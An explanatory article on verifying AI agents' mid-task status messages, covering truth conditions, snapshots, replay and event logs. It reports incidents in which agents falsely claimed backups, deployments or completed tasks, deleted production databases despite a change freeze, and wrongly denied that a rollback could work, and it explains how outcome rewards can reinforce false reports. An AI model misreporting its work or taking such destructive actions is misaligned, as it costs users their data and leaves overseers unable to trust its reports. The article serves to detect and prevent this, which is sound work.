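# Checking what AI agents say about their work while the work is still under way

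## Status messages and who relies on them

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and call other services. It can take many steps from a single instruction. On a long task, it also sends short notices about the state of the work, such as "file saved", "backup exists" or "all tests pass". A notice sent to a person or another agent before the task ends is a status message. The agent's closing account of the whole task is its final summary.

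Status messages differ from final summaries mainly in what the reader does next. Other work is often waiting on a status message, so its reader tends to act at once, while the reader of a final summary can check it at leisure because the work is over. If the status message is false, it may be too late to undo that action by the time anyone compares the final summary with the facts.

### The agent loop

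Anthropic describes how an agent works in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models. The model receives the instruction, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far. It responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request, for instance to run the test suite. The surrounding program executes the request and returns the result to the model as new input. This cycle repeats until the model produces a response with no tool call.

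In Anthropic's example, a model is told to fix some failing tests. It runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the two relevant files, edits one and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its last response is text only, a sentence saying that the bug is fixed. The loop in OpenAI's *Running agents* is essentially the same, except that it can also pass the conversation to another specialist agent.

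Status messages come from the responses in the middle of this cycle, where the model may write a line of text alongside its next tool call. Anthropic advises developers to read those responses if they want progress updates, and to read the last response if they want only the outcome.

A run produces a trajectory, which is the full, ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The environment state is the actual condition of the files, databases and services, regardless of what the agent has written about them. The model can observe that state only through tool results, which can be weak evidence. In trials with an artificial delay, *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) found that successful calls and passing health checks did not establish that a result had reached its target.

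*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), a study of whether agents report their progress correctly, separates what the environment records, what the model does and says, and whether the task ends well. It checks progress reports only against the environment's record, so a successful run can contain wrong reports and a failed run can contain accurate ones.

The model may not have access to the whole trajectory. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, Anthropic's toolkit replaces the older messages with a summary. That summary could include an early "backup saved" message but omit the command output behind it.

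### A backup, a migration and a deployment

Suppose an agent has to back up a company's customer database, migrate it to a new structure, and deploy, or put into service, the new version of the application that uses it. The migration copies customer addresses into a new table and then deletes the column that used to hold them.

The agent first runs a backup script, which creates an output file and calls a program to fill it. The program cannot log in to the database and stops, but the script does not pass the error on. The agent sees no error in the result, sends "backup saved", and the job continues.

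| Status message | Environment state when the agent sends it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| "backup saved" | The backup file exists and is empty | The migration starts |
| "migration applied" | The new table is in place and the old column is gone | The deployment starts |
| "deployment succeeded" | The new version is running | The agent writes its final summary |

Only the backup message is false, and an empty backup is a fairly ordinary fault. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had one in an incident that involved no AI agent (GitLab, 2017). During database work, an engineer stopped a mistaken deletion when only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB was left. According to the incident notes, the regular backups seemed to be producing files of only a few bytes. GitLab later wrote that when staff looked for the database dumps, the dumps were missing and the storage bucket was empty.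 It found that none of its five backup and replication techniques was working reliably or had been set up in the first place. Everyone had been relying on backups that nobody had recently opened, and GitLab ended up restoring a copy that was six hours old.

### What readers do with a status message

The most obvious reader is the user. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies real conversations between developers and coding agents. It points out that developers rarely follow each action. They hand over a task, come back to a report, and use progress updates and change summaries to decide what to review, accept or look into. In the example, the engineer who reads "backup saved" may approve the migration or, worse, may delete last week's copy to free disk space.

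Yang and colleagues collected a case that closely resembles the end of the example. An agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result on record came from an older version of the code. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started. A developer who believed the message would have stopped looking for the bug or started looking for a different one.

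Other agents also read status messages. An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task among other agents, called subagents, and acts on their reports. A hand-off is the point at which one agent's report becomes another agent's input. In Anthropic's toolkit, a subagent returns only its final response, so the main agent receives a summary of the work and not the transcript. That response ends the subagent's assignment, but it is a status message for the orchestrator because the larger job is still under way. If separate subagents handled the backup, the migration and the deployment, the orchestrator might know nothing about the backup except "backup saved".

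Published designs differ in how much an orchestrator does before acting on such a report. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a system for research and reasoning tasks, the orchestrator reads reports as workers finish, then sends out follow-up work, waits for more reports, or closes the subtask. When it closes a subtask, it also stops any work it no longer needs, so a wrong report could lead it to cancel the assignment that would have exposed the error.

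Two other systems attach explicit labels to reports. A subagent in *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026), which builds video games, returns "done", "partial" or "blocked". If the label is "done", the orchestrator validates the outputs, records the completion and moves on. If it is "partial", the orchestrator keeps the valid outputs and continues only when that is safe. If it is "blocked", the orchestrator waits. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) assumes its worker agents are unreliable and tabulates the ways a reported status can differ from reality. A worker may falsely claim that it has finished, that it is stuck or that the objective is impossible. There too, a claim of completion triggers a validation step, which then triggers the next job.

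Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature with a looser default, which is off unless a user enables it. Several agents share a task list, and some tasks depend on others. When an agent marks a task complete, the program unblocks the dependent tasks without any action from the user. A developer can write and attach a script that refuses the completion and sends feedback instead. According to Anthropic, agents also sometimes fail to mark finished work as complete, which leaves the dependent tasks blocked.

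The program that runs an agent's loop may also rely on status messages, but only to decide whether to continue. Wang and colleagues examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks make this decision. Thirteen rely on a signal that the model generates, and three on conditions that the framework computes. The documentation for the remaining one did not make clear which it uses. The frameworks were chosen for coverage, not sampled, so the count cannot be used to estimate a share for frameworks in general, but it does show that relying on the model's signal is common. That signal may be a fixed phrase in the model's text, a call to a special "finish" tool, or simply a response without a tool call.

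In one run, a simulated telephone-company support case, the agent had to restore a customer's connection to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the agent called the finish tool and the program stopped with the task undone. Most of the models tested were also less accurate about their progress in the middle of a task than at the end.

If an agent's loop stops at the first response without a tool call, a status message can end the run before the work is done. For example, an agent might write "backup saved, migration next" without attaching a tool call. The message may be true, but the loop ends before the database is migrated. Wang and colleagues ran agents under this rule in 12 scripted scenarios, and 45.5% of the runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted. They also found that OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, responds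 to a text-only reply by giving the run the status reserved for completed tasks, although it has a separate status for stuck runs.

The agent also reads its own record, because everything it has written comes back to it as input on the next turn. A widely reported incident with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, shows how an error can carry forward this way. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the agent tried to create a new directory, the command failed, and the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. It then moved the user's files one by one to the directory that did not exist, listed the old directory, saw no files there, and declared this stage of the work complete. The AI Incident Database records an allegation that the moves overwrote all but one file and that attempts to revert them reportedly failed. The agent's check could not distinguish a successful move from a loss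 of files, because the old directory would be empty in either case.

### Why a check of the final summary comes too late

In the example, suppose a reviewer checks every line of the agent's final summary against the environment. The new table exists and the new version is running, but the backup file is empty, so the reviewer has caught the false statement. However, the migration has already deleted the old address column because of the message "backup saved". If the copying step cut off long addresses, nobody can recover them from that file.

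The late check may also miss the error altogether. Say a scheduled job writes a fresh backup to the same place overnight, and the reviewer looks in the morning. The file is now full and readable, and the line about the backup passes. What it holds, though, is the database after the migration, which is no help to anyone who wants to undo the migration. The statement was false when the agent sent it and looks true when the reviewer reads it. (A summary that leaves out the backup gives the reviewer nothing to compare in the first place.)

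To protect the data, the check has to happen after the backup message and before the migration starts. Looking at the file's size would have been enough here and would have taken perhaps a second. Final checks are still useful. Where every step can be undone, checking late wastes only the time spent on work that someone must repeat. Even in the example, it is better to learn in the morning that no usable backup exists than during the next outage. Late checks are a problem when steps are irreversible, and agents with access to databases and live services routinely take such steps.

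### Reinforcement learning and outcome reward

Developers can build a check like this into the program around the agent. They can also try to train the agent to send fewer false messages. The usual method for training an agent on whole tasks is reinforcement learning.

Training changes a language model's policy, which is the rule that gives each possible next output a probability based on the conversation so far. For example, after a backup script finishes without reporting an error, a policy might send "backup saved" immediately in 70% of cases and check the file first in the other 30% (these figures are invented). During training, the agent attempts a task many times, and each attempt gets a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that the outputs in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. This requires someone to decide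 what earns a high score, but not to write out the correct sequence of steps.

A common choice is an outcome reward, a single score for each run that depends only on the end result. In the example, an automatic test could give 1 if the new version works with the migrated database and 0 if it does not. In one possible run, the agent sends "backup saved" although the backup file is empty, then migrates and deploys, and scores 1. In a second, it checks the file, repairs the login, makes a real backup and finishes the job, and also scores 1. In a third, it finds the file empty, reports that the backup has failed and stops for help, and scores 0.

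The test cannot distinguish the careless run from the careful one, so training strengthens the careless run's false message as much as the careful run's true one. The run that accurately reported a failed backup scored nothing, so training makes that report less likely. No one intended to reward false reports, but the score does not measure whether messages are accurate. Yang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, raise a similar concern that current reward signals may favour correct code and responses that announce completion, while faithful reporting is harder to measure.

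The developers could extend the test so that an empty backup also brings the score down to 0. That would help, but the low score would still apply to the whole run, including "migration applied" and "deployment succeeded", which were true. A mismatch penalty is narrower. It lowers the reward if the environment state contradicted a status message when the agent sent it. The training method has to apply this penalty to "backup saved" rather than to the whole run, or it will also discourage the two true messages. Whether it does so depends on how the training formulas divide up the score.

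## What makes a mid-task statement true or false

Anyone who wants to catch or penalise false status messages needs a rule for deciding which ones are false. If an agent reports only "Backup saved", a checker still has to know which database the agent means, which copy of it, what counts as saved, and what time the claim refers to.

### What a message is about

A message's truth conditions are the circumstances that would make it true. For a status message, they have four parts: the object, its version or place, the claimed condition, and the time. In the migration example, the object is the customer database. The version is the database as it was just before the migration, and the place is wherever the engineers would look for a copy to restore. The condition is that the copy contains the data and someone can restore it. The time is the moment the agent sends the message.

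"Backup saved" is true only if the object, the version and the condition are all right. In the example, the condition fails because the file is empty. The object would be wrong if the script had copied the test database by mistake, and the version would be wrong if it had left last week's file in place.

Few messages spell all this out, so the checker has to fill the gaps from the task and the conversation. A reasonable rule is to read into the message whatever the next step depends on. The engineers wanted a backup so that they could undo the migration, so "saved" means that someone could restore the copy. An empty file fails that test, even though it has literally been saved. If the file were a draft letter, "saved" would mean only that the text is on the disk. The rule leaves some questions open, such as whether "saved" requires a trial restore, and developers should settle them before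 the run.

### Real work, wrong version or place

Yang and colleagues collected several cases in which an agent had done real work but was wrong about where the work had ended up. The cases come from work reports, which the study defines as an agent's complete account of its work at some point in a conversation, not from messages sent halfway through a job. But the same errors can occur mid-task, because they don't depend on the job being over.

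One message said a service was "deployed and healthy" when it was still running an older commit (a saved version of the code). The service was healthy, so the message was wrong only about the version. A checker that tested only whether production was healthy would have passed the message, so it also had to check which commit was running.

In another case, the agent pushed a fix for a release workflow and told the user that it was "already on that PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge changes into a project. This one had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the fix was on the branch but not in the merged code. The agent's statement would have been true if it had pushed the fix before the merge.

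The third agent was asked to update a pull request. It merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork, which is that person's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. "Done" takes its meaning from the request, so the message was false, even though the tests had passed and the agent had pushed a branch. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

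*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) is a case study of ten claimed code fixes in a live multi-agent system. Four failed a check of the named code and the place that calls it, most often because the claim gave the wrong location for the fix. Ten claims are far too few to estimate how often such claims fail.

### Actions, effects, states and forecasts

Status messages also differ in how long they stay true and in what evidence they need.

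| Kind of statement | Example | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I ran the backup" | The agent carried out the action |
| Effect | "the file is saved" | The result of the action is in place when the agent sends the message |
| Persisting state | "a backup exists" | The condition still holds when the agent sends the message, however long ago it began |
| Forecast | "this will start normally" | The predicted event happens |

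Action statements are the easiest to check, because the agent's tool calls usually show whether they are true. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The agent wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. A true action statement also stays true, because later events can't change whether the agent ran a script.

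An effect statement claims more than an action statement, and an agent can easily slip from a true action statement into an effect statement. Many command-line programs ask a question before they act, but there is usually nobody at the keyboard when an agent runs them. If the software around the agent closes the program's input, the program falls back on a default answer and may finish with status 0, which conventionally means success. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a catalogue of such commands in *RECEIPT*. With closed input, 18 of 156 returned status 0 without performing the requested action. One was a delete command that leaves the files in place if it gets no confirmation. An agent could truthfully say it ran that command but would be wrong to say the files were gone.

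These commands were chosen because they prompt for input, so 11.5% is not a failure rate for commands in general. But the setting is common, since seven of the eight agent programs tested close the input when no terminal is attached. The opposite error is also possible. In one example, a migration script dropped a database and returned status 0, but the agent reported that the rows "are still present".

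A claim that a condition still holds needs recent evidence. If an agent wrote a backup at ten o'clock and says at eleven that a backup exists, the output from ten o'clock shows only that the file was there an hour ago. Some words, such as "resolved", also imply that the condition will not lapse by itself. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built a variant of one task in *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark of repairs to running software, in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once per second. In 17 runs on this variant, the agent reported the fault resolved 11 times, each time after a test write had succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned. In all 17 runs on the normal version, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly.

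The agent could truthfully have written "A test write has just succeeded." "Resolved" was false even during the second when the fault was absent, because the process that restored the fault was still running. Fu and colleagues present the test as evidence about their verifier, not about agents, and a rigged task with one agent configuration is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. It does show that an agent can base a statement on a recent, successful check that doesn't fully support it.

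A forecast is about the future, so a checker can rarely compare it with the environment when it is sent, but can ask whether the evidence justified it. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a plugin and ran it alone in a test that took 19 milliseconds, with a mock client in place of the real application. The agent wrote that the plugin "should start normally", and the user's next attempt hung. "Should" expresses some doubt, but the agent also assured the user that startup would not hang, and the test had not used the services that startup depended on. The evidence supported saying that the isolated test had passed and that startup in the real application was still unchecked.

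Some forecasts depend only on facts that are already settled when the agent makes them. Another agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. The user interface still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. The search could not return all the findings with the code as it stood, and a checker could have established that before the user tried it. It makes sense to treat such a forecast as false when the agent sends it. If the outcome depends on later events, such as whether a supplier's server stays up overnight, it is better to treat a wrong forecast as a prediction that failed.

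### The environment and the record

A status message can be judged against the environment state or the agent's own record, in both cases as of the moment the agent sends it. If the message contradicts the environment state, it is a mismatch. For example, the agent might report that a backup file is complete when it isn't. If the message goes beyond what the agent's record shows, it is an unsupported claim, even if it is true. This would be the case if the agent had seen nothing that showed the file was complete.

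The two standards can give different answers about the same words. Here are four histories that could lie behind "backup saved":

| | The record supports the message | The record does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True in the environment** | The agent restored the file to a test server and found the customer data | The agent never looked, but the backup had worked |
| **False in the environment** | The backup tool returned "success" with a plausible file size, but wrote nothing | The agent never looked, and the file is empty |

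When the agent reports success because its tool wrongly returned "success", its report is a mismatch but not an unsupported claim. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) calls one version of this an unsignalled failure, in which the tool returns a success-like status but its content is empty, cut short or corrupted. An agent that reads the content may be able to spot the fault, but if the whole result looks normal, it has no evidence that anything went wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which an action takes effect but the agent receives an error or a timeout. The statement "The payment failed" then matches the record but is false, and an agent that acts on it may pay twice.

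The lucky guesser, by contrast, sends a true message, so a check against the environment finds nothing wrong, and the engineer who relies on it comes to no harm this time. But the agent would have sent the same message if the file had been empty. A check against the record shows that the message was unsupported, provided that the check does not treat every unsupported claim as false. In their analysis, Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that go beyond what the record establishes from claims that are false.

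An agent that doesn't check a result and guesses it wrong can do damage quickly. In another case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an agent booking flights through a web page clicked an element and wrote "Perfect!" without taking the snapshot that would have shown the result. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status, and told the user that the booking was complete when it was not.

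Sometimes the record contradicts a message. A coding agent in Yang and colleagues' collection reported that pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, but it had created only four new files, and the directory listing showed ten in total. The agent could have found this error without running another command.

Reasonable checkers will disagree mainly about how much an agent may infer from its record. In one example from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran an installation command and said that the command had generated a particular file. The file had been absent before and the installation had succeeded, but the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but the study's automated detector flagged it. In another case, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to one line, which showed how many files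 the tool had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." The annotators did not accept this inference because that line can appear alongside errors, and a later check found one.

The backup in the migration example falls between these two. The script finished and the agent saw no error. Many programs print nothing when they succeed, so a lenient checker could accept "backup saved" as supported. The commands in *RECEIPT* that returned status 0 and did nothing are a good reason to be stricter. Yang and colleagues recommend matching the depth of checking to the decision that depends on the report, and by that test a silent script is too little evidence for deleting a column of customer addresses. But the same evidence can then support a message in one job and not in another, which makes it harder to label messages consistently. An agent can avoid the dispute by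 writing what it knows, such as "the backup script finished without an error; I have not opened the file". That message is true and supported under either the lenient or the stricter rule, and the engineer can see from it what to check.

Which standard matters more depends on who is asking. An engineer about to run an irreversible migration needs to know the actual state of the environment, and it doesn't help if the agent had good grounds for its mistake. Someone judging the agent's conduct has more reason to look at the record, since the agent could not have known what its tools didn't show.

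### When "a backup exists" stops being true

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost the production database its customers were using. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, founder Jer Crane said that a coding agent had deleted the database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The backups were lost with the database because wiping a Railway volume, the storage unit that holds the data, also deletes all of that volume's backups, as Railway's documentation warns.

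Suppose an agent had written "a backup exists" a minute before the call, meaning those volume-level backups. The message would have been true when sent, so the later deletion would not make it a mismatch. The same message sent a minute after the call would have been false, and therefore a mismatch, even though the agent could cite a tool result from its earlier check. Including the time and place of the check, as in "backup present on the production volume at 14:02", would at least let the reader see how old the evidence is and that the copy shares a volume with the original.

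Whether the statement is true also depends on which backup the agent means. According to Crane's post, as reproduced by ETC Maryland (2026), PocketOS restored from a three-month-old backup, the most recent it could recover. Abdelwahab gives the provider's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reporting that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any backups, and that it later recovered the database. After the deletion, "a backup exists" was therefore false if it meant the recent copies on the volume, but true if it meant the older copy, which lacked the last three months of reservations. It was probably also true if it meant any copy held by the provider, although Crane had no way of knowing that.

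The deletion itself may have begun with a mistake about which data it would affect. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* quotes the agent's explanation that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, the environment for testing changes. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to an action. If the agent had sent "deleting the staging volume" just before that call, though, the message would have been wrong about which data was at risk, and a correct one might have prompted somebody to stop the deletion.

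### Denials

Crane wrote that for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Telling him at that point that "the data is unrecoverable" would have been false. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

An agent reportedly made a false denial in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, a coding platform, when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told him a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data, and in a post quoted in the AI Incident Database, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible but "the rollback did work".

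The denial was false when the agent made it, because a means of recovery already existed in the environment. It is less clear whether the denial was also unsupported, because the published accounts do not show what the agent had checked. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. To support the denial, the agent would have needed either an authoritative statement that no rollback was available or checks that ruled out every route to recovery.

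It is generally harder to show that something doesn't exist than that it does. One good file is enough to show that a backup exists, but showing that there is none requires searching every place where one might be. An agent that has looked in one directory can say that it found no backup there. If it says that no backup exists, the reader may give up on a remedy that would have worked. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known what he later learned, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion instead of relying on it.

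### What a correction changes

Suppose the agent in the migration example sends "backup saved", opens the file a minute later, finds it empty and writes "correction: the backup is empty". The first message was false when the agent sent it, and the correction doesn't change that. But the correction may greatly reduce the harm. If it arrives before the migration starts, the engineers lose a few minutes. If it arrives after the old column is gone, they only learn why they cannot get the addresses back.

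If an agent says a backup works when it doesn't, quietly repairing the backup later does not make that statement true. But if the agent correctly reports at ten that a backup exists, and someone deletes it at eleven, a message at noon that no backup exists is an update rather than a correction, because the first report was true when the agent made it.

An agent also has to correct a false statement everywhere it appears. In the case from Yang and colleagues, when a user questioned the to-do count, the agent recounted and had to correct a status file as well as the conversation. The corrected file then went into a pull request, and the user downloaded the updated version. In the case of the misdirected push, the agent had to push the changes to the contributor's fork before "Done" could be true. A training scheme might reduce the penalty for an error that the agent promptly corrects, but it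 would still have to count the original message as a mismatch.

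## Checking a statement against the state at that moment

A late check can pass a message that was false when the agent sent it, as with the overnight backup in the migration example. It can also fail a true one, for instance if the agent correctly writes "all tests pass" and then makes another edit that breaks a test. A checker therefore needs the environment state from the moment the agent sent the message.

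Sometimes the final state no longer shows what the agent's message described. For example, a second export may overwrite the file from the first, or a service may restart with different settings. Checking the message then requires a saved or rebuilt copy of the earlier state.

### From message to verdict

The check has five steps:

1. Detect the message and work out what it claims. A program can do this if the agent reports in a fixed format. Free text needs a person or another model to pick out the object, the version and the condition, and "backup saved and tested" contains two claims.
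2. Fix the time of the message, meaning its place among the tool calls as well as the clock time.
3. Recover the environment state at that point.
4. Test the claimed condition in that state.
5. Record the verdict together with the evidence for it.

For the second step, the runtime (the program that runs the agent) can number its records. The runtime in *L3M* (2026) also timestamps each record to the millisecond. The order of the records usually matters more than their clock times, because the agent changes the environment through tool calls. If one response contains both "backup saved" and the call that starts the migration, the checker should compare the statement with the state before that call. Clock times matter when something else, such as a scheduled job, is also changing the environment.

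The fourth step needs a postcondition, a yes-or-no test of whether everything an action should bring about is in place. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, the postcondition for recording an invoice is that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. Testing only that the row exists would let a half-finished write pass. A program can't work out the postcondition from the tool call, so developers have to write one for each kind of action.

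The test must also leave the environment as it was. A web request, for example, can wake a sleeping service and so make the statement "the service is running" true. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for agents that operate desktop software, allows its verifier only read-only shell commands, such as testing for a file or listing processes. When a condition needs a test that writes, such as a trial restore of a backup, the checker should run the test on a disposable copy.

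A check also has to account for when the evidence dates from. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores recorded agent runs against event logs, using fixed rules and no model as judge. If the question is what an employee could have known on 5 March, an answer that relies on a document from 12 March is invalid even if it is correct. By the same logic, a full backup file at noon does not show that the file was full at ten. In one of Flynt's cases, two language models acting as judges gave an answer 0.85 or higher, while GroundEval gave it 0 because the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. This is only one case, but it is a good reason to base the verdict on tool results rather than on how plausible the message sounds.

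### Snapshots

A snapshot is a stored copy of the environment at one moment. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent's tool calls in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and can capture the sandbox's state between any two calls. A runtime could request a snapshot whenever the agent sends a status message. The copying can run while the model generates its next response, which can keep it from adding a noticeable delay.

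Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured snapshot times on coding tasks. Two existing sandboxes took about 840 and 1,072 milliseconds per snapshot because they copied far more than had changed. On average, only 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of file data changed between steps. Their system, DeltaBox, stores only the changes, which cut the work to 10.83 milliseconds per snapshot. It restored a state in 1.86 milliseconds on average when a prepared copy was still in memory. These are the developers' own figures, but if they hold elsewhere, taking snapshots at a hundred messages would add about a second of work to a run.

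The snapshot has to cover running processes as well as files, because a copy of the files alone can't show whether a server was running. The process and file copies must also come from the same moment, or a restored process may try to open files that no longer exist.

Snapshots don't capture state outside the sandbox. *Belayer* (2026), a recovery system for training runs, excludes remote services that the agent can write to from its guarantee. In *Agent libOS* (2026), restoring a checkpoint leaves the state of outside providers at its current value. If the customer database in the migration example were hosted by a cloud provider, a restored ten o'clock snapshot would connect to the database as it is now, with the old column gone. The runtime therefore has to query the provider when the agent sends the message and save the answer.

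### Replaying the run up to the message

If nobody took a snapshot, the checker can rerun the recorded tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment, up to the message. Wang and colleagues used this method, called prefix replay, to find the correct progress value before reading each report. It needs only the trajectory and the starting environment, so it can work on old recordings.

Replay takes longer as the run gets longer. *REPOT* (2026), which replays plans to find the last valid state, needs up to *n* environment steps for a plan of *n* actions, but no model calls. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls and sends a message after each. Replaying from the start for every message takes 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 calls, while a single replay that pauses at each message takes 40. Dong and colleagues also timed a baseline that copied the files back and replayed the earlier actions. Each restore took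 14.2 seconds. Repeating the actions took 51% of that time, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took most of the rest.

Replay recovers the right state only if the same calls have the same effects the second time. A missing package, a random choice, the date or a changed web service can make the effects differ. *Trace2Eval* (2026) checks for differences by comparing the replayed tool results with the recorded ones, and its agents repair the starting environment when they don't match.

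The false message in the backup example would pass that test. The script prints no error whether or not it reaches the database. If the login works in the fresh environment, the replay writes a full backup, the output matches the recording, and the checker accepts the message. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence about any tool that doesn't report its failures, and such tools are the most likely to have misled the agent.

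One way to avoid the randomness is to return each call's recorded result instead of executing the call again, as *Repair or Resample?* (2026) does for the part of a run before the point under study. This also avoids sending an email or a payment twice. However, it reconstructs only what the agent saw, and not the actual state at that moment. For example, returning a recorded "success" for a file write doesn't create the file. This method can therefore find claims unsupported by what the agent saw, but not mismatches between claims and the actual state.

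### Event logs

The third method is to have the runtime record every change as it happens. *ESAA* (2026) describes the general idea, called event sourcing. The system adds each state change to a log that nobody edits afterwards, and computes the current state from the log. To get the state at ten o'clock, the checker applies only the events up to ten o'clock.

Logging takes little time. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reports that saving an event takes less than a millisecond and recovering from a crash takes less than 20 milliseconds. Randomness is also less of a problem, because the log can hold the results. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores model and tool responses so that replaying the log reproduces the run exactly, without new model calls.

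A statement can only be checked against what the log records. L3M recovers the conversation from its log. A log like that shows that the backup script ran and returned no error, but it shows that the backup file is empty only if something recorded the file's size. ESAA narrows this gap by letting agents only propose changes, which a separate program validates, applies and logs. *SenWorld* (2026), a simulator, sends all changes between its parts through one event system and also stores a full snapshot at each time step, so its developers can check the log against the actual state. A live company database lacks this control because an engineer or a scheduled job can change it without the agent's runtime detecting the change. The runtime also has to write the log, because entries written by the agent can contain the same errors as its messages.

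The three methods complement each other fairly well. For a new system, it makes sense to log every tool call, take a snapshot at each status message, and query outside services immediately. Replay is mainly useful for recordings that have neither snapshots nor a complete log, and the checker should leave some messages in those recordings undecided.

### Claims that are not settled yet

Suppose an agent writes "deployment succeeded" when two of four servers have the new version and the other two are still updating. The message is false when the agent writes it, even if the rollout finishes five minutes later, and a checker that can see the state of the servers can mark it false. The agent could truthfully have written "deployment started".

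The checker may also be unable to tell whether a statement is true, because some databases and cloud services briefly return the old value after a successful write. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* therefore gives its verifier three possible answers: true, false and unknown. After an "unknown", the checker can wait and look again. But a new version found running at noon may not have been running at ten, so the later check settles the earlier claim only if it shows when the change happened, for example through a completion time in the deployment record.

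Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAMMA*, built this kind of waiting into a robot-manipulation system, which they tested only in simulation. One model watches the camera frames and proposes lines of text for a shared memory, and another reads the memory and chooses the robot's next subgoal. A verifier compares each claim with the camera evidence and returns one of four verdicts:

- **Admit:** the claim takes effect.
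- **Defer:** the claim waits and has no effect. The robot keeps its previous subgoal, and the verifier checks the claim again at every step until it can settle it or the episode ends.
- **Correct:** the verifier replaces a wrong detail, such as an object's coordinates, with the value that the evidence supports.
- **Reject:** the verifier discards the claim, because it is a duplicate or because a dedicated program determines that kind of fact.

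In one test, the model claimed that the robot had pressed a button that was still visible in every frame. The verifier deferred the claim, the robot tried again, and the verifier accepted the claim when the button disappeared under the gripper. Without deferral, the success rate fell from 84.4% to 56.7% on one button-pressing task and from 35.6% to 13.1% on another. The average over all 16 tasks fell only from 66.0% to 62.7%, because few tasks depend on judging a press. With no verifier, the average was 51.2%.

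Deferral works for deciding when a robot should move on, but it can't be used unchanged in a training score. The claim about the button was false when the model first made it, and a score based only on the later "admit" would miss that. A scorer has to keep the result of the first check and use later evidence only to fill in what was unknown at the time.

StructAgent handles uncertainty with a simpler rule. Each requirement of a task starts as "pending". The verifier changes the status to "verified" if it confirms the requirement, or to "invalidated" if it finds contrary evidence, and otherwise leaves the status unchanged. The agent's own claim of completion never changes the status. In one run, the agent appeared to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier found no matching file and left the step pending. The task moved on only after the agent recovered and a later check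 found the image on the disk.

Wu and colleagues compared the StructAgent verifier with one that judged only from screenshots. They reviewed 100 mid-task cases in which the two disagreed and found that the StructAgent verifier was right in 63 and the screenshot verifier in 31, while 6 were unclear. Much of the StructAgent verifier's advantage came from files, command outputs and application state that a screenshot doesn't reliably show. The screenshot verifier tended to be right when the StructAgent verifier had relied on an outdated check or on a sign that only resembled success.

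Under this rule, an inconclusive check leaves a step's status unchanged, which is safe for a pending step but risky for a verified one. If the agent verified a backup at ten and the checker can't reach the storage at eleven, the status remains "verified". Among the remaining failures, Wu and colleagues found runs in which the system had missed that a later action had undone earlier progress. A time limit on each verified status would help, but it would require more checks.

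### Testing before trying again

An unknown result also makes retrying risky, because an action that timed out may already have worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* therefore puts a wrapper of ordinary code around each tool call. When the response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and tests the postcondition. If the test returns true, the wrapper reports success. If the result is unknown, it waits and tests again, up to a limit. It repeats the action only if the test returns false, and it includes an identifier that lets the receiving service discard duplicates.

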